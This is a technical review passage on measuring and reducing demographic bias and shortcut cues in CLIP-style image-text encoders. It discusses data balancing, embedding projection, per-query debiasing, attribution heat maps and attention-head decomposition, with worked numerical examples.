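Larger models aren't reliably less biased. *FairerCLIP* (2024) reports the same skew for sex (0.206) in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and its much larger ViT-L/14, and nearly the same skew for race (0.743 and 0.768).

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 encoders on tasks that included recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. An encoder that uses gender as a shortcut for this task will typically do worst on blond men. Accuracy on the worst-off group had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the number of parameters and 0.57 with the size of the training dataset, but larger models often also differ in their training data. In 26 comparisons that changed only the size of the vision transformer, the larger model did worse on this group 16 times, with an average loss of 0.6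 points.

Training on more data can worsen stereotypes. Birhane and colleagues used portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset to compare two ViT-L/14 models, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on the English part of LAION-2B. Girrbach and colleagues summarise the result as an increase in harmful stereotypes with the larger dataset, such as labelling Black and Latino men as "criminal".

These findings are compatible. More examples can help an encoder separate hair colour from gender because hair colour is visible. But a portrait doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, so more captions with the same slant only reinforce the association.

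### Balancing the training data

If these associations come from the training data, developers can try to reduce them by changing the data. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind did this with an algorithm that balances how often each group appears and how often it appears with particular concepts. Developers must specify which groups and concepts to balance, so the algorithm may not reduce bias involving attributes that nobody labelled.

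Balancing tended to improve classification but could hurt retrieval. When it was combined with filters for data quality, a base-size SigLIP model lost no performance, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 77% to 77.5%. Balancing isn't meant to stop an encoder from distinguishing gender or race. An encoder trained on equal numbers of male and female nurses can still tell men from women, which it needs to do to handle searches such as "a male nurse".

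Balancing how often each group appears with each word may also leave some of the bias in place. Girrbach and colleagues could not predict about a third of the variation in gender associations from these direct pairings. They suggest that some bias spreads indirectly, through words that often occur together.

### Removing directions from the embedding

Most developers can't retrain a large encoder, so many remedies change its embeddings afterwards. The simplest finds a direction v of length one that separates the groups, for instance by comparing the embeddings of "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and subtracts it from each embedding x:

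$$x'=x-(x\cdot v)\,v$$

Plain projection gives inconsistent results. In the comparison by *FairerCLIP*, it lowered the skew for sex from 0.206 to 0.146 in the ViT-B/32 model but raised it to 0.349 in the ViT-L/14. A calibrated version, which also uses pairs of prompts that should have the same embedding, did better in all four tests.

Removing one direction from the embeddings also isn't enough to remove the information about gender. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, trained linear probes to predict gender from CLIP embeddings of FairFace photographs. Accuracy was 94.7% on the original embeddings, 92.9% with one direction removed, 67.7% with five removed and 59.3% with ten removed (chance is 50%). Replacing the 100 coordinates most predictive of gender, out of 512, lowered accuracy only to 94.0%.

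Removing more directions can damage information about other attributes. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for race, the gender probe's accuracy also fell, to 68.3%. When they removed ten directions for age, it fell to 55.5%, lower than when they removed ten for gender itself.

The final version of the method used five directions. On photographs of people in 52 occupations, it reduced the gap between men and women from 11.6 to 9.9 in a ViT-B/32 model and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The paper's formula for this gap can't give values above 3.9 percentage points with 52 classes, so the figures are probably differences in accuracy within each occupation. Most of the gap remained even though a linear probe could no longer predict gender well. In image search, the skew fell from 0.172 to 0.070, which is about what a random draw would give.

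A nonlinear classifier may recover an attribute from embeddings even when no linear classifier can. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested LEACE, a method that makes the average embeddings of two groups identical with the smallest possible change. They used it to erase one facial attribute at a time from the embeddings that CLIP, SigLIP and two other encoders produced for celebrity photographs. On new photographs, a linear classifier recovered the erased attribute with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90.

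He and colleagues also prove that this kind of erasure has an unavoidable drawback when the attribute is associated with the task. Suppose 80% of the women in a collection are nurses but only 20% of the men, and a classifier gives every nurse a score of 1 and everyone else 0. The average score is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Erasing gender means making these averages equal, for example by lowering every woman's score by 0.3 and raising every man's by 0.3. Female nurses then score 0.7 and male nurses 1.3, so a nurse's score now depends on gender. The margin between a female nurse and a man who isn't a nurse also shrinks from 1 to 0.4.

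In the celebrity photographs, erasure reduced accuracy mainly in comparisons between people from different groups. These comparisons contributed 0.011 to 0.014 to the loss in AUROC on average, and 0.031 to 0.039 for the third of attribute pairs with the strongest associations.

### Learned prompts

Berg and colleagues (2022) added learned vectors to the text query without changing the encoder. They trained these vectors against a second model that predicted a person's group from the similarity scores. Zhao and colleagues tested the published vectors on image search. The skew fell from 0.172 to 0.150 for ViT-B/32 but rose from 0.188 to 0.203 for a CLIP model whose image encoder is ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The standard deviations were about 0.1, so neither change is reliable. The gap between men and women across the 52 occupations fell by 9% and 6% respectively, with almost no change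 in accuracy.

The downside was much larger when Zhao and colleagues used the method in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. When prompts specified a man or a woman, the share of pictures that showed the wrong gender rose from 2% to 43%.

Learned prompts change only the text, so they can't remove anything from the image embeddings, which may limit how much they reduce bias. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reports that retraining only CLIP's image encoder on gender-swapped data eliminated the measured gender gap in one of two tests and nearly eliminated it in the other. This suggests that much of the bias is in the image encoder. Developers can also switch off attention heads that carry demographic information.

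### Adjusting each query

A correction that applies to every query also affects queries that have nothing to do with people. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore decide for each query whether to apply one. They compare the best-matching picture's score for the query with its average score for descriptions of the demographic groups. If the query's score is not at least 0.02 higher, they treat the query as sensitive. For sensitive queries, they adjust the text encoder in ten small steps that reward good matches and penalise pictures from groups over-represented among the top 1,024. They then restore the encoder to its original state.

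Han and colleagues compared this method with three others on a ViT-B/16 model, setting up each correction with UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. FACET's photographs of people are less uniform, and many were taken from a distance. The first four numeric columns show the skew, and lower is better.

| Method | UTKFace, gender | FairFace, gender | FACET, gender | FACET, age | ImageNet accuracy |
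|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.478 | 0.744 | 68.3% |
| Dropping coordinates | 0.070 | 0.133 | 0.459 | 0.745 | 67.8% |
| Removing directions found from prompts | 0.179 | 0.161 | 0.460 | 0.635 | 65.1% |
| Adjusting images and text together | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.456 | 0.746 | 68.0% |
| Adjusting each query | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 0.742 | 70.4% |

(The accuracies are for the gender corrections.) Several methods worked on close-up faces, but only the per-query adjustment greatly reduced the gender skew on FACET, and it barely reduced the age skew there. Han and colleagues think hair and clothing still indicate gender from a distance, while signs of age are harder to see. According to *SANER* (2024), most earlier papers on such methods reported results only for FairFace, where this problem wouldn't have shown up.

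Most of the gain in ImageNet accuracy comes from the larger CLIP model that Han and colleagues used to score matches during the adjustment. With a scoring model of the same size, accuracy rose only to 68.7%. The adjustment also slows queries, from 4.5 milliseconds with plain CLIP to 111 for non-sensitive queries and 467 for sensitive ones.

The method pushes results towards equal shares for all groups. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong for some tasks, and they advise against high-stakes use without further validation. Like learned prompts, the method leaves the stored image embeddings unchanged, so anyone with access to them can still use them to predict gender or race.

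### From an association to a harmful decision

A skewed association doesn't necessarily lead to a harmful decision. An encoder that ranks women higher for "nurse" may still be equally accurate on X-rays of both sexes, because reading X-rays doesn't involve matching people to occupations. Siddiqui and colleagues raise the possibility of biased hiring but didn't test a hiring system.

Ramos and colleagues directly tested whether more biased encoders produce more biased systems. They selected ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, connected each to the same frozen language model, and trained the connection on the same data. They then measured bias in the systems' captions and answers to questions about pictures. None of the 28 correlations between encoder bias and system bias was statistically significant; the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). They argue that training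 makes the different encoders' outputs alike by pulling them towards the same language model.

This is weak evidence that encoder bias is harmless. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also covers only systems that transform the embeddings before using them.

When a system uses the similarity score itself, the link is much more direct. Ramos and colleagues cite work by Ghate and colleagues (2025) that found that CLIP's biases affect zero-shot tasks. If a recruiter searches a database of portraits for "a photo of a surgeon" and contacts the first hundred people, the group contacted will reflect the skew in the ranking. The blond-hair test also connects a shortcut to outright errors, because each photograph has a correct label.

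Further training doesn't always remove the problem either. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier work on vision models which found that bias from the original training persists when the data for the new task is scarce or itself biased. Medical datasets are often small, so results from systems trained on hundreds of thousands of everyday pictures may not apply to them.

To link an association to harm, researchers would have to test the queries and thresholds that a system actually uses, on pictures with known correct answers, and compare error rates between groups. They could then use edited photographs like those of Chen and colleagues to check whether the decision changes when only the face changes. The most direct evidence would come from weakening the association in the encoder and checking whether the gap in error rates also shrinks.

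## Tracing a match to regions of the image

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an image contributed to its match score with a particular text. They can expose a bad cue that nobody suspected, whereas swapping a background or editing a face exposes one only if someone already suspects it. They usually produce a heat map, which is laid over the image and colours each patch by its contribution. If the map for "polar bear" is strongest over the snow, the encoder is probably relying on the background.

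### Heat maps from gradients

The image encoder never receives the text, so a heat map of the class token's attention to each patch is the same for "dog" and "grass". *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the map depend on the text by using the gradient of the similarity score.

In the last layer, the attention step adds a vector o to the class token, and o is a weighted sum of vectors v_i, one for each patch. The gradient w = ∂S/∂o measures how much the similarity score S rises when each coordinate of o rises slightly. The heat for patch i is

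$$H_i=\max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

where c runs over the coordinates and λ_i is the patch's weight. Suppose a patch on a dog has the vector (3, 1), a patch on the grass has (1, 2), and both have weight 0.5. If the gradient for "dog" is (0.2, −0.1), the dog patch gets 0.25 and the grass patch gets 0. If the gradient for "grass" is (−0.1, 0.2), the dog patch gets 0 and the grass patch gets 0.15.

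Zhao and colleagues made two changes to get clearer maps. They replaced the real attention weights with the raw attention scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because nearly all the real weights are close to zero. They also merged the layer's attention heads into one, because maps made with separate heads highlighted some of the surroundings too. The resulting maps partly describe a calculation that the real encoder doesn't perform, and they may miss a background shortcut, which would appear in the surroundings. The formula also hides any region that counts against a match with the text.

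The maps seem to help people predict CLIP's behaviour. In a test with 34 participants, the share who correctly guessed which of two captions CLIP scored higher rose from 67.6% without maps to 80.0% with them. But everyone did the round without maps first, so practice may explain some of the gain, and the reported p-value of 0.032 is one-sided.

### Which regions make two images similar

BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), needs no text. It splits the similarity between two images into contributions from pairs of regions, one region in each image. LRP traces a network's output back towards the input, dividing each unit's contribution among the units that feed it in proportion to what they supplied. BiLRP uses it as follows:

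1. Compute both images' embeddings and their dot product.
2. For each coordinate k of the embedding, use LRP to split its value among the regions of the first image, and do the same for the second.
3. For each pair of regions, multiply their contributions to the same coordinate and add up the products.

With r_k(a) for the contribution of region a in the first image and r′_k(b) for that of region b in the second, the pair's score is

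$$R(a,b)=\sum_k r_k(a)\,r'_k(b)$$

Suppose two photographs each show a garbage truck and a logo, and embeddings have only two coordinates. In the first coordinate, truck and logo contribute 0.1 and 0.5 in one photograph and 0.2 and 0.6 in the other. In the second coordinate, the trucks contribute 0.3 and 0.2 and the logos nothing. The similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.54. The two logos together supply 0.30 of this and the two trucks only 0.08. (The rest comes from pairing a truck with a logo.)

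This calculation needs no labels, so it can show that an encoder relies on a bad cue before anyone trains a classifier on its embeddings. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) applied it to a ResNet-50 version of CLIP and found that the model matched two photographs of garbage trucks largely by a logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images without captions, relied on the truck itself.

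To test whether this mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then put the logo on every test image so that it no longer indicated a garbage truck. In a second test, on 16 kinds of fish, they kept only photographs that included people.

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
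| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP, repaired | 85.2% | 85.0% | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP lost 4.5 points because of the logo and the other encoders lost less than one, which is good evidence that the shortcut shown in the map was real. The repair removed the channels in an early layer that responded most to text, much as Dyslexify switches off attention heads that respond to text in images. In fish photographs, BiLRP showed that all three encoders trained without labels responded to the people, and that CLIP focused on their faces. But CLIP lost only 2.7 points in that test, hardly more than the 2.0 lost by the network trained on labels, so the evidence that this cue harms CLIP is much weaker.

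BiLRP also showed that the medical encoder PubMedCLIP relied on annotations. In each case, someone had to look at pairs of images and recognise that the cue was irrelevant. A few striking pairs also don't establish how common the problem is.

### Masking groups of patches

Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), the method that Agarwal and colleagues used to sort CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal, removes parts of the picture and measures how the score changes. It first groups patches with similar embeddings into clusters, for instance a bird, the water and the sky. For each cluster, it then blocks all attention to those patches in every layer and recomputes the similarity score. With s for the original score and s_k for the score without cluster k, the cluster's importance is

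$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

If the score is 0.26 for the whole picture, 0.20 without the bird, 0.23 without the water and 0.25 without the sky, their importances, as shares of the summed drops, are 60%, 30% and 10%. The percentages are hard to interpret when removing a cluster raises the score. Masking one cluster at a time, like removing attention heads one at a time, can also miss redundant cues, such as a bear and snow that would each be enough for a high "polar bear" score.

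Deletion and insertion tests check whether such maps are faithful, meaning that the highlighted pixels affect the encoder's output. A deletion test removes the pixels with the highest map scores first, 0.5% of the image at a time, and records CLIP's accuracy after each of 100 steps. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the pixels in the same order. For a faithful map, average accuracy over the steps should be low for deletion and high for insertion. The table gives results for ImageNet, with maps for the correct label.

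| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |

CCI's lead was larger in image retrieval on COCO, where its deletion score for the top five results was 0.106, against 0.267 for Grad-ECLIP. Agarwal and colleagues' figures for the older methods match those Zhao and colleagues had published, so any difference in how the two groups filled in deleted pixels would affect the comparison.

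The choice of what fills the hidden regions matters because a picture with holes is unlike anything in the training data. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after researchers blacked out random squares. A drop in accuracy may therefore come from the pattern of holes rather than the loss of the hidden pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that this effect could make explanations from LIME, a popular masking method, indistinguishable from random ones.

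This problem affects vision transformers less. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) explains that a researcher can leave out some of a transformer's image patches, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid. CCI uses this property by blocking attention. But Agarwal and colleagues evaluated CCI with a deletion test that replaces pixels with random noise, so the test still has the problem.

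### Background reliance when objects are small

COVAR, the benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues built to use with CCI, contains 50 photographs of each of 33 kinds of object. An image-editing model placed every object on 20 backgrounds, and further edits changed its size, viewpoint or orientation, producing 396,000 pictures. An error counts as background-driven if the CCI map for the wrong label overlaps mainly with the background.

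The new backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model by an average of 24 points compared with the original photographs. The loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 points, depending on the class. On these pictures the model scored 52.2%, and the background drove 15.6% of its errors. Changing the viewpoint halved accuracy to 26.1% but barely changed the background's share of errors. Shrinking the object lowered accuracy to 25.0% and raised that share to 33.9%, so background-driven errors rose from about 7% to 25% of all pictures.

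Part of this rise may come from the measurement, because when an object covers only a few patches, a cluster that extends one patch beyond its edge already lies largely on the background. The result is still a reason for caution with small lesions in large images. Smaller patches seem to help. Among encoders trained on DataComp-1B, the background accounted for 50.7% of small-object errors with 32-pixel patches and 30.5% with 16-pixel patches.

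### Finding the regions behind errors

Inspecting heat maps one by one is slow. RaVL (Region-aware Vision-Language learning) instead searches a whole labelled dataset for image features that cause zero-shot errors, without needing labels for the features themselves. It divides each image into regions, embeds each region with the encoder and clusters the embeddings (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024, *RAVL*). One cluster might contain flowers and another butterflies.

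Two measures then pick out suspicious clusters. The influence score looks at misclassified images that contain the feature, from classes where accuracy is lower with it than without it. It is the share of these images in which the region that best matches the wrong label belongs to the cluster. RaVL discards clusters that score below 0.25. It ranks the rest by performance gap, which for cluster c and label y is

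$$G_c^y=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}},n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}\,(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}})$$

Here n is the number of images with label y, and p is the encoder's accuracy on them. "In" marks images with the feature, and "out" marks images without it. Suppose the encoder recognises 90% of 80 butterflies with flowers and 40% of 20 butterflies without. The difference in accuracy is 0.5 and the fraction in front is 0.4, so the gap is 0.20. The fraction reduces the weight of gaps that rest on a few unusual images. RaVL adds up the absolute gaps over all labels.

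To test the method, Varma and colleagues planted cues in training data, such as a red rectangle that usually accompanied one digit, or one everyday object that usually accompanied another. They fine-tuned encoders on these data and kept 654 that had clearly learned the cue. On average, 61.8% of the top ten regions that RaVL returned contained the cue. A random ranking scored 21.2%, and the four earlier methods did slightly worse. The paper reports a 191% improvement over the closest alternative, which was the random ranking. Among the 168 encoders with the strongest shortcuts, RaVL reached 91.1% and the best earlier method 42.0%.

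These results are optimistic because the researchers gave every method the correct outlines of the objects, which a real user wouldn't have, and because real photographs were harder. For one CLIP model tested on 171 planted cues in COCO, RaVL's figure was 46.0%.

RaVL then retrains the encoder with a loss that pushes the suspicious regions away from the correct label and pulls the other regions towards it. Where the first stage worked well, accuracy on the worst-off group of images was 39.1%, compared with 31.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. A much simpler method, showing the encoder more examples from rare groups, reached 37.8%, so RaVL's retraining improved on it only slightly.

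RaVL also found likely shortcuts in encoders nobody had tampered with. CLIP's ViT-B/16 model recognised fast-food restaurants 48.2 points more often when the picture included a shop sign. But a sign is reasonable evidence of a restaurant, so a large gap alone doesn't show that a cue is illegitimate.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that does not need labels. It uses a generative model to caption every image, extracts the things the captions mention, and compares how often each appears in the top search results and in the whole collection. In a search of face photographs for "person" with the encoder AIMv2, Asian women were over-represented in the top results by 18.7 percentage points. Of the 15 such associations that could be checked on a second collection, 14 were in the same direction.

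The method can work with imperfect captions. If the captioner mentions 80% of real smiles and wrongly reports a smile in 10% of other faces, a true difference of 20 points appears as 14 points, with the same sign. Parent and colleagues prove this in general, but they assume that the captioner is equally accurate on the top results and the rest. The method also can't find anything that captions leave out, such as a faint mark from a particular scanner.

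### Linking words to regions

A single heat map for "a black dog beside a red car" can't show whether the encoder linked "red" to the car or to the dog. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, argue that a similarity score depends on such pairings and not on individual features. Their method showed that CLIP matches parts of captions to image regions, but how well it does so varies greatly between kinds of object.

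FIxLIP, by Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, hides random sets of words and patches and records the score each time. It then fits the formula

$$\hat{\nu}(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

where M is the set of visible words and patches, e_i is the effect of one of them alone, and e_ij is the extra effect of two together. Suppose the score is 0.10 with everything hidden, 0.12 with only the word "dog", 0.13 with only the dog's patch and 0.25 with both. The interaction is 0.25 − 0.12 − 0.13 + 0.10, or 0.10.

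Each word or patch stays visible with probability p. Setting p at 0.7 instead of 0.5 keeps the masked inputs closer to natural ones. The separate encoders also mean the method needs much less compute, because after embedding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts, every image can be scored against every text, giving a million scores.

Baniecki and colleagues tested this on an image made of four pictures, paired with a text that named all four objects. They measured the share of each explanation that linked words to the right pictures. A random explanation would score 0.25. Grad-ECLIP's single map scored 0.28, FIxLIP scored up to 0.86, and Moeller and colleagues' method scored 0.92. FIxLIP did better on deletion and insertion, probably because it also includes the effects of individual words and patches.

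In one picture of a doll hanging between two parking meters, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch that read "dollar". An ordinary heat map could have highlighted the same patch without showing which word it matched.

A ViT-B/16 model with 196 patches and 30 pieces of text has 25,425 pairs, so FIxLIP typically examines only the most important patches and words, which makes its explanations less faithful. Medical terms add another difficulty because BiomedCLIP's text encoder can break them up. It splits "saddle embolus", a clot at the fork of the lung artery, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, use grammar to hide or show such terms as a unit. This gave more readable maps and a slightly better deletion and insertion score on short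 captions (0.79 against 0.73), but a slightly worse one on long captions.

### What a heat map leaves out

A faithful map highlights the regions the encoder relied on, which may lie outside the object. If an encoder recognises polar bears by the snow, the map should highlight the snow. A close fit to the object is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. CLIPSurgery's maps overlap better with the outlines of objects than Grad-ECLIP's do, but they do worse on the deletion test.

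In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether heat maps from generative medical models highlight the image regions the models use. They hid each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn and measured how the answer changed. For the standard MedGemma model, the correlation between a patch's attention and its effect was −0.098, so the map did not show which regions affected the answer. Five other kinds of map did no better on MedGemma models. On a second dataset, the correlation for attention was 0.061.

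Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that the test works because maps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers matched radiologists' outlines better than chance. But maps from one tuned MedGemma model also beat chance, by a wider margin than those from one of the classifiers, and the paper doesn't report the patch-hiding correlation for either classifier. Hiding one patch at a time also misses evidence that is repeated across patches. The results are a good reason to distrust attention maps from generative models, but Sadanandan and Behzadan didn't directly test Grad-ECLIP or CCI on an image-text encoder.

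Even a faithful map shows only which region affected the score, not which property of that region. When CLIP labels a jaguar as a cheetah, the CCI map can correctly highlight the animal without explaining the mistake. A map over a banana doesn't show whether the encoder used its colour or its shape. Zhao and colleagues investigated this by comparing maps for several pictures. The map was hottest over the yellow areas in a photograph and a colour drawing, but over the curved outline in a pencil sketch. They infer that CLIP relies more on colour than shape when colour is available. A stronger test would change one property and keep the other, for example by turning the banana blue.

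## Breaking the embedding into attention heads and concepts

Splitting up the embedding, instead of the picture, can help show which property of a region affected the score. Each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to the class token, so the image embedding x is a sum of parts:

$$x=c_0+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c_{l,h}+\sum_{l}m_l$$

Here c_{l,h} is the contribution of attention head h in layer l, m_l is the contribution of that layer's small network, and c_0 comes from the token's starting value. These vectors lie in the same space as the text embeddings, so each has a dot product with the embedding of a text such as "polar bear". These dot products add up to the similarity score once the image and text embeddings are scaled to length one.

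Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, measured which parts matter by replacing them with their average over many pictures, an ablation that removes whatever a part contributes about one particular picture. Replacing all the small networks at once lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1.1 to 3.2 points in three OpenCLIP models, and replacing every attention layer before the last four also had little effect. These tests measure only direct contributions to the sum, so an early layer can still matter a great deal by changing the input to later heads.

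### Describing a head in words

Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan to describe the attention heads in the last four layers of a ViT-L/14. It takes as input a head's outputs for many pictures and a pool of 3,498 short descriptions generated with ChatGPT.

1. Compute the dot product of every description with every output.
2. Pick the description whose dot products vary most from picture to picture.
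3. Remove that description's direction from the outputs and from the other descriptions, then repeat.

The second step looks for descriptions whose fit varies across pictures, because one that fits every picture equally well doesn't help identify what the head distinguishes. The third step keeps near-synonyms from filling the list.

The top descriptions for one head were of shapes, such as a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Other heads had descriptions of colours, numbers of objects or places. One head's list consisted of single letters, which is consistent with the text-reading heads that Dyslexify switches off. When the researchers kept only 60 described directions per head and replaced everything else with its average, the model reached 72.8% on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% when intact.

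Many heads, though, got a mixed list of descriptions. These heads may have no single role, they may have one only in combination with other heads, or the pool may lack the right words. The last possibility is a particular concern in medicine, because if a pool of everyday descriptions never mentions chest drains, a head that responds to them will get some other description.

### Switching off the location heads

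Suppose a photograph shows a waterbird on land. The heads that respond to the bird add 0.20 to the score for "waterbird" and 0.18 to the score for "landbird", and the heads that respond to places add 0.05 and 0.09. The model wrongly chooses "landbird", which scores 0.27 against 0.25 for "waterbird". Replacing the place heads' contributions with their average over all pictures, say 0.07 for each label, raises "waterbird" to 0.27 and lowers "landbird" to 0.25, so the model chooses correctly.

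Gandelsman and colleagues tried this on the Waterbirds dataset. They read the descriptions, marked the heads that dealt with places, and replaced each one's contribution with its average. The table shows accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model did worst.

| Encoder | Intact | Location heads averaged out | Ten random heads averaged out, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
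| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

The ViT-L/14 model gained 25 points without any retraining, 15 more than with the best random choice. This is good evidence that its location heads helped cause the errors. The largest encoder gained only six points and still did worse than guessing on its worst group. The method also requires knowing in advance that the background is the problem.

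### Heads that carry gender

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used the same sum to look for demographic information. Using 25,416 FACET photographs of people in 42 professions, they averaged each head's output for each profession and compared the averages with text embeddings for the profession and for groups of people, such as "woman" or "elderly". They treated a head as suspect if its output pointed clearly towards one group more than the others and was also relevant to the profession.

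The search picked out 4 of the 384 heads in a ViT-L/14 for gender. The researchers measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when men and women in a profession get the same mix of predicted labels and 1 when the labels separate them completely. Averaging out the four heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers gave a mean V of 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

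The overall change was small, but it was much larger for doctors, and most of it came from a single head in the final layer.

| Heads averaged out | Male doctors labelled doctor | Male doctors labelled nurse | Female doctors labelled doctor | Female doctors labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| One head in the final layer | 38.3% | 37.8% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
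| All four | 38.3% | 36.7% | 29.6% | 55.3% |

Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because the encoder had been using gender to identify some of them correctly. Yasser and colleagues therefore present ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

They chose the thresholds for suspects by trying 2,400 combinations and keeping the one with the lowest V on the same photographs, but did no such search for the random heads. That favours the suspects, but probably not by enough to explain the result. If random changes in V follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002, the largest drop among 2,400 would typically be about 0.007, well short of the observed 0.019.

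The same procedure mostly failed for age. The encoder recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, and averaging out three suspected heads left the figure for older guards unchanged. The test included only 29 older guards, so this is weak evidence, but the overall measure for age also barely changed, from 0.224 to 0.222. Information about age may be spread over many heads, or the text embeddings may be a poor guide to it.

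### Heads with consistent descriptions

Removing a few suspect heads cost no accuracy overall, but removing every head with a clear role costs a lot. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, took the top five TextSpan descriptions of each head in the last four layers and had ChatGPT name the concept they shared. Three other language models then judged whether each description fitted that concept. The concept consistency score is

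$$\text{CCS}(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbb{1}[\,T_i\text{ fits the concept of head }h\,]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if all three judges agree that description T_i fits, and as 0 otherwise. A head whose list reads "a meadow", "a smoky plume", "flowing water bodies" and so on can score 5 for "nature".

In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, 10 of the 48 heads scored 5. Switching them off lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday pictures, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Switching off the heads that scored 0 or 1 lowered it only to 65.4%, but there were only four. Switching off 10 random heads is a fairer comparison, and that also lowered accuracy much less. Effects were smaller in the larger models, where the same information may be available from several heads.

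Switching off the consistent heads also tended to reduce bias in searches for 104 occupations. On FairFace, gender skew fell in all six models and race skew in five, by 0.3% to 14% of its original value. Madasu and colleagues conclude that the heads most important to CLIP's performance also contribute most to its social bias.

The evidence for the second half of that claim is weaker. Race skew rose slightly in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and on a set of synthetic photographs, gender skew in the ViT-B/16 rose from 0.81 to 2.03 on the paper's scale. The bias tables also have no comparison with removing random heads. Removing a fifth of the late heads may simply make an encoder worse at matching faces to occupations, and a ranking closer to random has less skew regardless of what those heads did.

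### Writing an embedding as a list of words

Heads are an awkward unit for this purpose, since one head can mix several properties and one property can be spread over several heads. SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings) ignores the network's structure and breaks up the final embedding by meaning. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, collected the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from LAION-400M captions, after removing near-duplicates and unsafe content. Their text embeddings form the columns of a matrix C. For an image embedding z, SpLiCE finds the weights w that solve

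$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i$$

The first term rewards a close reconstruction of the embedding, and the second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero and typically leaves 5 to 20 words. The method doesn't allow negative weights, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. It first subtracts the average image embedding from z and the average word embedding from each column, to allow for the gap between image and text embeddings.

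If the word vectors were at right angles to each other, each weight would be the word's dot product with z minus λ, or zero if that were negative. With λ at 0.2, a picture with dot products of 0.7 for "beach", 0.5 for "dog" and 0.1 for "sunset" would get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Real word vectors overlap, so similar words can account for the same part of the embedding, and a larger weight on one tends to mean smaller weights on the others.

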